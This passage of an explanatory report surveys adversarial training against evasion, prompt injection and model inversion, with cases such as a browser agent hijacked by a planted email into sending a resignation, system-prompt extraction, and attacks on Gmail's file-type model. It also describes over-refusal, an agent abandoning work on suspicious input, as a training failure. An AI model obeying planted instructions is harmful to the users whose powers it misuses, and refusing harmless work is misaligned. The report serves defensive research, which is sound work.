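# Adversarial training against evasion, prompt and inversion attacks

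## Three kinds of attack and the idea of training against them

In adversarial training, developers generate attacks on a machine-learning model during training and teach it to behave correctly under them, to make it harder to attack. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, which can mistake a road sign with a few stickers on it for a different sign. Developers have since applied it to language models and, with some changes, to models that leak private data.

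This report covers three kinds of attack. Evasion attacks alter an input so that a model gives a wrong output. Prompt attacks use text to hijack or misuse a language model. Model inversion attacks reconstruct private data from a model. All three target a trained model in use, unlike poisoning, which tampers with the training data.

Much of the vocabulary for these attacks comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published in March 2025 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and a claim that a defence "works" means little without one.

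### Evasion

Gmail checks attachments for malware in stages, because running the best scanner on every file would cost too much. It first does a quick comparison with known malware. Then a small neural network called Magika helps identify the file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner specialised in that type. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Magika rather than the scanners. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF, the file goes to a scanner built for another file type and gets through.

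The attacker here wants to deliver malware by email. Google had published Magika, and Gmail was running a version with the same parameters, so the attacker has white-box access. This means they can read the model's parameters and calculate which changes to a file will most increase the model's error. They can change any byte that the file format lets them change, such as the text of a comment.

Changing thirteen bytes was enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases across seven common file formats, and every file still worked as before. So few changes were needed partly because Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of any file. With Gmail's permission, the researchers also tested the whole pipeline. After getting around Gmail's separate rules on file extensions, they delivered a malicious PDF to another of their own accounts.

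The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change the assumed attacker may make. For Magika it is a number of bytes, and for images it is usually a limit on how much the pixels may change, small enough that a person sees no difference. Such a limit makes sense for images but much less for malware, because nobody looks at the bytes. Nasr and colleagues concede that a file with 1,000 altered bytes is still perfectly good malware if it still does its damage. Their byte counts measure how fragile the model is, not a limit that would stop a real attacker.

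Mahmood, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) grant in *Beyond stop signs* that the famous demonstrations of evasion have stayed largely academic, which has made such attacks easy to dismiss. Evidence of real attacks is mixed. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 deliberate evasions. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not computed anything. A defender who trains only against mathematically optimal attacks may therefore be preparing for different attacks from the ones they will face.

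### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A language model receives its instructions and its data as text through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command.

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent, a language model that reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack found by the company's own testing program, which planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions and resigned for the user instead of writing the reply.

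The attacker in this case wants the agent to misuse the powers the user has given it. The attacker only needs to control the contents of one email, which anyone with the address can send. An outsider would have only black-box access to the model, meaning they could send queries and see the responses but nothing more. OpenAI's testing program also had access to the agent's reasoning.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its user or developer did not authorise. The Atlas attack is indirect prompt injection, because the text was in data that the model read during another task. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions that override the developer's. A customer might get a company's chatbot to recite its system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation and may regard as a trade secret.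 Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of such prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset.

A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. NIST's taxonomy groups jailbreaks and direct injection as "direct prompting attacks". The techniques overlap heavily, and planted text can carry a jailbreak too. The difference matters for training because a model should refuse a jailbreak, but when it encounters an indirect injection it should ignore the planted text and finish the task, since the user asked for nothing wrong and is usually the victim. An agent that stops work whenever an email looks suspicious resists the attack but is too unreliable to be useful. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and it is the easiest way for this kind of training to go wrong.

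### Model inversion

Search engines and chatbots that look things up often convert text into an embedding, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers that captures its meaning. Companies store these lists in databases, sometimes assuming that nobody can turn them back into text. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested that assumption in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* using commercial embedding services from OpenAI and Mistral.

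The attacker has obtained some stored embeddings, perhaps from a breached database, and wants to recover the original text. They know which service produced the embeddings and can send it text, but cannot see inside it. They don't change the victim's text or the model. The attacker can collect millions of passages with their embeddings and use these pairs to train a second model that turns embeddings back into text.

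For OpenAI's service, this second model recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capital letters and spacing. The figures for Mistral's were 31.6% and 18.5%. The instructions were sentences of 60 to 80 characters, and the health-related ones were medical questions and requests, often in stock phrasing, so these figures don't measure the recovery rate for patient records. A fuller attack could also recover more, since Elaasar and Lopes ran a light version. The attack's inventors reported 92% exact recovery of somewhat longer passages in 2023, though on other data and with other settings.

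Another form of inversion targets the people in the training set. Against a face recogniser with one class for each person, the attacker picks a name and adjusts a candidate picture until the model scores it highly for that name. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, trace this to a 2015 algorithm that adjusted the pixels directly. On deep networks that approach tends to produce meaningless patterns that score well, so later attackers search among the outputs of an image generator trained on public photographs. The search is easiest with white-box access, but Zhou and colleagues also describe attacks that need only the predicted label. The resulting picture represents the class, and may be recognisable as the person without matching any photograph in the training set.

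Authors disagree about which of these attacks count as model inversion. Vassilev and colleagues use the term for the reconstruction of class representatives, while Zhou and colleagues also include the recovery of an input from an embedding or an internal activation (one of the intermediate numbers a network computes on its way to an answer). The wider usage is convenient, but it covers attacks that expose different groups of people, and a defence can easily protect one group without protecting the other. Reconstructing a class exposes people whose data went into training, while reconstructing an input exposes someone who used the system afterwards, whose text or picture the model may never have trained on.

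Two other privacy attacks, membership inference and verbatim extraction, get confused with inversion. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether it was in the training set. Even a yes or no can be damaging if the training set was a study of patients with a rare disease. A common method exploits the fact that models tend to make smaller errors on examples they trained on. Verbatim extraction works on generative models that have memorised parts of their training text. Given the opening words of a memorised passage, such a model may continue with the rest, including email addresses and phone numbers, so the attacker gets the real text without having to reconstruct it.

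### The training loop

Adversarial training repeats one cycle. The developer simulates an attack on the model as it currently stands, measures where the model fails, and updates its parameters so that the correct behaviour becomes more likely on those inputs. Then the developer attacks the updated model, because the old attacks no longer show where it is weak. (In mathematical terms, the developer minimises the model's error while the attacker maximises it.)

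Nasr and colleagues tried a version of this on Magika. For each training file, they made a copy with up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes changed to raise the published model's error, and gave the copy its true label. They then trained a private model on the originals and copies together. It resisted small attacks better, but attacks that exceeded the budget used in training succeeded nearly every time. Accuracy on ordinary files also fell, from 99% to 97% with a budget of 10 bytes and to below 90% with 15. At Gmail's volume, that would mean many misrouted attachments. The trial was a mild form of the loop because the simulated attacks always targeted the published model, not the private one as it changed.

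Gmail eventually deployed a different defence, in which a secret key scrambles the bytes before the model reads them. An attacker who practises on the public copy learns little of use. With large resources and 50 changed bytes, such an attacker succeeds about 20% of the time. Someone who obtained both the key and the private model could still break the defence.

For Atlas, OpenAI runs the loop with a language model as the attacker. It trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scores well. The attacker can test a draft injection on a simulation of the agent, read the agent's response, and revise the draft several times. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that currently succeed against it, and in December 2025 it released one agent retrained this way to all Atlas users. The attacker is an automated red team,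 a red team being a group of people or programs assigned to find a system's failures. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduces a model dedicated to red teaming, and the company's previous models proved highly vulnerable to it.

Vassilev and colleagues list adversarial training as one of three classes of defence that have proved resilient against evasion. The others are randomised smoothing, which takes the model's most likely answer over many noisy copies of an input, and formal verification, which proves that no change within the allowed limit can alter the output. They add that training on stronger attacks produces a more resilient model, but that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs and requires a lot of computation to generate new attacks throughout.

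Most rival defences did badly. Vassilev and colleagues cite one paper that defeated 13 of them with adaptive attacks, which are designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. The paper urges anyone who proposes a defence to design such attacks against it rather than only run well-known ones. Good results provide very little evidence that a defence works if the evaluation lacked a strong adaptive attacker.

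The taxonomy is less encouraging about language models. It lists adversarial training as one option among many and warns that models remain highly vulnerable to direct prompting attacks. Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that prompt injections will sometimes succeed and to limit what a hijacked model could do. Nine months later, OpenAI said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

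The loop does not work for inversion attacks without changes. An evasion attack makes the model give a wrong answer, and the developer can train it to give the right one. But a model can leak information while answering correctly, as the embedding services did when they returned the correct numbers. With no error to correct, the developer needs another way to measure failure.

To train against inversion attacks, developers usually simulate the attacker with a reconstruction model, which they train to rebuild private data from whatever the main model exposes. In Zhou and colleagues' formulation, the defender tries to increase the distance between the reconstruction and the real data while preserving the main model's accuracy on its task. These aims conflict because the model needs some information about its inputs to perform the task. The defense is also hard to judge because it depends on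 the simulated attacker. Poor reconstructions might mean that the private information is gone, or only that this particular reconstruction model was weak.

Perhaps for that reason, NIST's taxonomy does not list adversarial training among its defences against privacy attacks. It recommends differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the result of a computation. Developers usually obtain it by adding noise during training, which somewhat reduces the model's accuracy. The guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses, but it covers only the training records. It would not protect a customer whose text the finished model embeds later.

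### Counting successes over repeated attempts

The standard measure of an attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of targets it breaks. A target might be one file to misclassify or one task to hijack. Attackers can usually try again, so evaluators also report ASR@k, which counts a target as broken if any of k attempts succeeds.

The two numbers can differ greatly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.5%, which looks like a strong defence, an attacker has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and about a 98% chance in 800.

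| Success rate of one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 98% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |

If a defence makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, an attacker needs roughly ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. To keep an attacker with 800 attempts below a 5% chance of success, the defence would have to reduce the success rate of a single attempt to about one in 15,600.

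Real attempts are seldom independent. Suppose attacks always succeed against one target in 200 and never against the other 199. The average success rate is again 0.5%, but ASR@k stays at 0.5% however many times the attacker tries. If the attacker learns nothing between attempts, the formula applied to the average rate gives the maximum possible ASR@k. An attacker who learns from each failure can exceed that value. The OpenAI testing program works this way, so a success rate from single attempts isn't enough to determine how well a model would resist it.

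The number of attempts an attacker needs depends on the attack. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a software security non-profit, estimates that evasion and inversion take thousands of queries for someone with no knowledge of the model, and about a tenth of that for someone with full knowledge. Prompt injection may take dozens to hundreds of crafted inputs, or a single ready-made one. Rate limits help when an attack needs many queries. At one query a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week, which leaves time to notice it. Rate limits do not help against an injection that works the first time, or against an attacker who practises on their own copy of the model, as anyone could with the public version of Magika.

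## Training classifiers on worst-case inputs

Image classifiers are the best-studied case of adversarial training, because the attack is simple to state: change the pixels slightly so that the model gives the wrong label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training loop as one formula, and most later methods are variations on it:

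```
minimise over θ:   E(x, y) [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input such as a photograph, and y for its correct label. E(x, y) means the average over the data. The attacker adds δ, a list with one number for each number in the input, whose size ‖δ‖ may not exceed the perturbation budget ε. The loss grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. For each input, the attacker picks the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the developer looks for parameters that keep the average of these worst losses low. With ε = 0, the formula describes ordinary training.

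The size of a change δ can be measured in several ways, including the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line length of δ. Most work on images uses ℓ∞. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8.

If the inner maximum is low for a photograph, no allowed change to the photograph fools the model, whatever method the attacker uses. But nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so developers run an attack that approximates it and train on the resulting inputs.

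### Attacks that follow the gradient

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for every pixel value, whether raising it slightly would make the model more wrong or less. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

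```
attacked input = x + ε · sign(gradient of loss with respect to x)
```

Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such tiny changes work. Suppose a model computes its score by multiplying each of n inputs by a weight and adding up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, the attack shifts the score by ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with n even when ε stays the same, and even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. They tested the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, on a scale where 0 is blank paper and 1 is ink, the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

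For a linear model, FGSM gives the exact worst case. The loss of a deep network curves, so the direction that is worst at the starting point may stop being worst a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step takes a value outside the budget, the "projection" moves it back to the edge. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget.

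Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD gets to the true maximum loss by running it from 100,000 random starting points around the same image. The runs ended at quite different points but with nearly the same loss. The team conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients will do much better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should also withstand other gradient-based attacks. They acknowledged that there could be isolated points with much higher loss that no gradient method finds.

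### One training step

A full step of PGD training looks like this, where α is the size of an attack step and η the learning rate:

```
take a batch of training pairs (x, y)
δ ← random values between −ε and ε
repeat k times:
    g ← gradient of loss(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input
    δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
    cut every value of δ back to between −ε and ε
θ ← θ − η · gradient of loss(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
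```

The last line treats δ as fixed, although the attacker would choose a different δ once θ changes. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neural networks meet neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

Suppose a model has three inputs with weights (1, −2, 3) and outputs +1 when the weighted sum, or score, is positive. For the input (0.5, 0.1, 0.2), whose correct label is +1, the score is 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.9, so the output is correct. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), is 0.34. An attacker who may change each coordinate by 0.2 lowers the first and third, which have positive weights, and raises the second, which has a negative weight. The input becomes (0.3, 0.3, 0), the score drops to −0.3, and the loss rises to 0.85.

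The developer now takes one gradient step, with a learning rate of 1, on the attacked input. For this loss, the step adds 0.57 times the attacked input to the weights, where 0.57 is the probability the model gave the wrong answer. The weights become (1.17, −1.83, 3), and the worst-case score rises to about −0.20. The model still fails under attack, so the developer repeats the attack and the gradient step.

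| | Weights | Clean score | Worst-case score | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (1, −2, 3) | 0.90 | −0.30 | 0.85 |
| After one step | (1.17, −1.83, 3) | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| After four steps | (1.64, −1.36, 3) | 1.29 | 0.09 | 0.65 |

After four steps, no allowed change can flip the answer. The third weight never changes because the attack always sets the third input to zero.

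Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM-attacked digits, which cut its error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more, since random changes mostly cancel out. But Mądry and colleagues found that with larger perturbations, a network trained on FGSM examples learned to handle the narrow set that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD, a stronger attack.

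Training on PGD worked better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, their network, trained with seven attack steps, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack with ε = 8/255. PGD training also required a larger network, because a robust boundary between classes has a more complicated shape. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task failed under PGD training and put every image in the same class.

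### The cost of the inner attack

Each attack step needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to get the gradient, and the steps must run one after another. A training iteration with k attack steps therefore does roughly k + 1 times the work of an ordinary one. The true multiple is a bit lower because attack steps don't need gradients for the parameters. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the multiple at nine for the ten steps now common on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) says the method is hard to scale up because attacks must be generated during training.

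Developers can greatly reduce computation by taking fewer attack steps, with only a small loss of robustness. Some "fast" methods take a single step from a random starting point, which avoids much of the trouble with plain FGSM. One of these reaches 43.2% robust accuracy on RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard, compared with 44.0% for the 2017 PGD method, which used a larger network. The best results since then have come from using more computation.

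### TRADES and its current form

The min-max formula trains only on attacked inputs and has no separate term for clean ones. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES, which splits the two:

```
loss(θ, x, y)  +  β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x), p(x + δ) )
```

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input. In the second, p(x) is the list of probabilities that the model gives to each class, and KL is a standard measure of how much two such lists differ. The attacker looks for the change that most alters the model's answer, whether or not the answer was right. The loss has two terms because a model can fail under attack in two ways: it gets the clean input wrong, or it gets the clean input right but a class boundary lies within ε of it. The first term reduces errors of the first kind, and the second pushes boundaries away from the data. A larger β makes the model more robust but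 less accurate on clean inputs.

RobustBench lists results for both methods on the same architecture. The 2017 model correctly classifies 87.1% of clean images and 44.0% of images under attack. The TRADES model correctly classifies 84.9% and 53.1%, although Zhang and colleagues used a very slightly smaller perturbation budget.

TRADES is still in use. Bartoldson and colleagues used it, with β = 5 and ten PGD steps, to train the top CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard. The training data has changed most. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images, and they added 300 million from an image generator, mixing seven generated images with each real one. They also averaged the network's parameters during training. A separate model trained without real photographs reached 71.7% accuracy under attack, about two points below the best model.

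### Results on RobustBench

RobustBench scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the leaderboard then also shows the lower accuracy. The measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, since a better attack may still exist.

| Model | Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
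|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 7.9/255 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Best on CIFAR-100, 2023 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| Top ImageNet entry, 2024 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). ImageNet has full-sized photographs in a thousand classes, and its usual budget is half as large, so its 62% can't be compared directly with the 74% on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports similar accuracy for two large ImageNet models on a sample of 1,000 images. One scored 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust, and the other 78.8% and 60.1%. Developers had trained both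 with only three attack steps.

The gain on CIFAR-10 since 2017 is large, at about 30 points. But even with only ten classes, the best model still fails on a quarter of the images under changes that most people would barely notice. Progress on the leaderboard has also stopped, at least for now. Bunzel notes that in July 2026 its newest model dated from 2024.

### Gradient masking

An attack can fail because no harmful change exists within the budget, or because the attack could not find one. Some defences cause only the second kind of failure, through gradient masking. They make the gradient vanish or point in useless directions, so attacks that follow it miss inputs that still fool the model.

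Training on FGSM can accidentally produce gradient masking, in which the network learns a loss surface that curves near each training image so that single-step attacks fail. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that FGSM-trained networks resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones, which is a symptom of this problem. A sound defence should not show this pattern, because an attacker who can read the parameters could ignore them and run the black-box attack.

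RobustBench lists several defences whose scores fell when evaluators tried further attacks. One, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero, which makes the gradient change abruptly. Its score fell from 18.5% under AutoAttack to 7.4% when evaluators added more restarts and an attack that uses no gradients. Another defence put a component based on differential equations on top of an existing robust model and scored 71.3%. Its score fell to 64.2% when evaluators tested it on attacks made against the original model.

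The most instructive case is MeanSparse, a component that flattens small variations in a network's internal values. Its inventors added it to networks that others had already trained adversarially. One of these networks got the highest AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10, 75.3%. An adaptive attack, which replaced the flattening step with a smooth stand-in when computing gradients, lowered that to 73.1%, below the 73.7% that the network scores without MeanSparse. A second CIFAR-10 network fell from 72.1% to 68.9%, compared with 71.1% without MeanSparse, and RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table shows a drop from 44.8% to 42.3%, compared with 42.7%. In all three cases, the adaptive attack eliminated the apparent gain. The top ImageNet entry also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.1% is an AutoAttack score, so it is probably somewhat too high.

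None of this casts doubt on adversarial training itself. After years of attempts to break the 2017 model, AutoAttack lowered its measured accuracy under attack only from 45.8% to 44.0%. The RobustBench maintainers treat standard and adaptive attacks as complementary, because adaptive attacks take a lot of expert time and cannot be standardised.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues made the main argument for an unavoidable cost in 2019. Imagine a task with one strong clue that matches the correct label 95% of the time, and thousands of faint clues that each match it only slightly more often than chance. A classifier that averages the faint clues is right nearly every time. But an attacker can shift each of them a little, and together these shifts reverse the average. A classifier that must withstand the attack has to ignore the faint clues and accept 95%. More data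 would not help it, because the faint clues are real information that happens to be fragile. (Which clues a robust model relies on also affects how much it leaks about its training data.)

The argument proves that a conflict can exist, but it doesn't show how closely real photographs resemble the imagined task. People recognise objects accurately and are hard to fool with small changes, which suggests that the conflict is not built into object recognition. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that much of the tension comes from the usual definition of robustness, which requires the model to give the same answer everywhere within ε of an input, even where the right answer should change. They proposed a definition under which accuracy and robustness need not conflict. In a small early counterexample, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the error rate on clean digits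 from 0.94% to 0.84%.

In practice, robust models have nearly always been less accurate. Bunzel compared 186 of them with ordinary models. Under ℓ∞ budgets, the average loss in accuracy relative to ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Only two of the matched models beat their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point. This comparison is imperfect because about half the matches rely on a related architecture. Against the best ordinary classifiers, the average losses were 12, 29 and 18 points, but these also reflect differences in design and training data unrelated to robustness.

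Robust models give up less accuracy on clean images than they used to. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of newly listed robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. On CIFAR-100, according to RobustBench, a method that blends the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one correctly classifies 83.1% of clean images and 41.8% of images under attack, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for the best purely robust network. Gaining eight points of clean accuracy for one point of robustness is a good trade, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that existing models have reached a fixed limit. However, part of the gain comes from the accurate network, which is a strong classifier in its own right, and the user has to run two networks.

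### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted curves that predict robustness from model size, amount of data and image quality. The curves level off near 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10^21 for their best model. They estimate that 10^30 operations would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors.

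They then investigated why the curves stop at 90%. AutoAttack had fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and 727 did not recognisably show the labelled object. Some now looked like a different animal. Assuming people would be right on every image the model got right, their average accuracy is 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. With the 727 images removed, the model scores 79.5% and people 96.5%. Three colleagues are a tiny sample, but it is plausible that a perturbation of 8/255 is sometimes enough to change what such a small picture shows, which accounts for part of the gap between the model and people. About 17 points remain, and by these estimates more computing power alone will not close that gap at any realistic price.

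Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for adversarial examples. They generated images that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat", and measured in how many independent directions those images vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class vary in roughly 20. The region these images occupy extends in nearly every direction, so it passes close to every other image, and a small change is always enough to move an image into it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, as the theory predicts. But even in the most robust networks, only a few classes had regions with nearly as few dimensions as real photographs. This evidence is correlational, so the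 reduction in dimensions could as easily be a result of robustness as its cause.

Scaling without adversarial training helps modestly against cruder attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times the data cut attack success by 3.2% on average, and ten times the model size cut it by 13.4%. The attacks included random noise, masks and changes of style. None used the model's gradients, so we can learn little from the results about attackers who optimise their inputs.

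The outlook is better for text classifiers. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) analyses language models trained to sort text, for example into spam and non-spam, and then trained against a gradient-guided search for harmful added text. On two of the tasks, a model ten times larger needed only about 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation to bring attack success below 10%, so larger models needed proportionally less. The 10% target is looser than the one for images, and the result applies to a search of fixed length.

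### Attacks outside the trained set

The min-max formula covers only the changes that its ε and norm allow. In the three-number example, four training steps produced a model that withstands every change of up to 0.2 per coordinate. But if the attacker lowers just the third coordinate, whose weight is still 3, by 0.5, the score falls by 1.5, from 1.29 to −0.21, and the model fails again. A patch or sticker on an image is a roughly similar attack, since it changes a few pixels as much as the attacker likes.

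When attacks of the same kind exceed the training budget, accuracy sometimes collapses and sometimes declines more gently. Like the retrained Magika, the 2017 network for handwritten digits collapsed soon after attacks exceeded its training budget of ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) trained models that match pictures with text at a budget of 1/255 and attacked them at 4/255. The model using its proposed method still classified 68.9% of a set of pet photographs correctly. Some limit always exists, because an attacker who can move every pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture uniformly grey, as Mądry and colleagues point out.

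Attacks bounded in a different norm from the one used in training are a harder test of a network. On a CIFAR-10 image, the largest change that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows has about the same ℓ2 length as turning a single pixel from black to white. An ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the change where it does most damage, and ℓ∞ training doesn't include such inputs. Mądry and colleagues tested their digit network against ℓ2 attacks using PGD and found good resistance even to large changes. In 2018 Schott and colleagues attacked the same network with a wider range of methods, including ones that use no gradients, and found it highly susceptible both to ℓ2 attacks and to attacks that alter only a few pixels. The resistance measured earlier was at least partly due to gradient masking.

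Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik reported in 2020 that PGD training did little against physical attacks such as patterned spectacle frames that fool face recognisers or stickers that fool road-sign classifiers. When they trained instead on images in which the attacker fills a small rectangle, the networks resisted both attacks well. Adversarial training could therefore defend against physical attacks, but only when the training examples imitated them reasonably well.

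The same holds for changes that nobody designed as attacks. Zimmerli found that adversarial fine-tuning helped networks cope with altered shapes and structure but not with altered colours. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, text classifiers of every size trained against random added text failed to reach the 10% target against the stronger gradient-guided search. Go-playing programs trained against known attacks have similarly lost to new ones.

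Reznik and colleagues dropped the budget. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently label differently, and asked 60 people which of the two labels fitted. Each of the four classifiers they used agreed with people about half the time, but the average had to be half because the two models in a pair always gave different answers. In a fairer test on the same pictures, 17 other robust models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These models had learned to keep their answers stable near real photographs, but evidently without learning to distinguish a lion from a golden retriever the way people do.

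### Certified defences

Certified defences replace the search for the worst case with a proof. In one common method, the computer treats each pixel as a range from x − ε to x + ε and works out, layer by layer, the range of scores that could result. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed, including ones not yet invented. For a linear model the range is exact. In the three-number example it runs from −0.3 to 2.1 before training, so the proof correctly fails. In a deep network the ranges widen at each layer, and the developer has to train the network to keep them narrow, which greatly reduces accuracy. RobustBench lists one such model from 2020 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It classifies 44.7% of clean images correctly and provably withstands every allowed attack on 32.2%. Its accuracy under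 AutoAttack is 32.6%, only slightly above the proven figure. The top adversarially trained model more than doubles both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, though it is also a much larger network than the certified one, which has five layers. Like the training, the certificate covers only changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, so it does not protect against a sticker.

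## Training language models to ignore injected instructions

Training against evasion usually starts from a limit ε on how much the attacker may change the input. Prompt injection has no natural limit, because someone who plants text in an email or a web page can write as much as they like. The user is safe only if the model treats that text as information rather than as an order. Developers therefore train models to separate instructions they should follow from data they should only read. Some recent methods also search during training for injected text that the model still obeys, then train the model to ignore it, as in full adversarial training.

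### Why the search is harder in text

PGD finds a harmful image in about ten steps because it can nudge every pixel value a little in the direction of the gradient. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker has to replace whole tokens instead of adjusting them slightly. The gradient roughly indicates which replacements might help, but the attacker has to run the model on each candidate to check.

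The best-known attack of this type is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a string of tokens to the injection and improves it by swapping one token at a time. In *LOCALALIGN*, Gong, Liu and Wang (2026) ran GCG with 500 steps and 512 candidates per step, or about 256,000 trials for one injection. They estimate that running GCG inside their training would take 31,928 GPU-hours, compared with about five for ordinary fine-tuning.

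In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried six versions of training on attacks that change the tokens' embeddings. Embeddings are easier to attack than the tokens themselves because their values can change gradually. All six versions worked less well than training on simple, fixed injections. Basic attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed injections. One version also cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 46.5% to 25.9%.

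The remaining option is to use attacks in which another language model writes injections in ordinary prose and revises them. Each attempt still requires a call to the model under attack, and usually calls to the attacker and a judge. Until recently, most published defences trained on injections made from templates instead of searching for them.

### Ranking the sources of text

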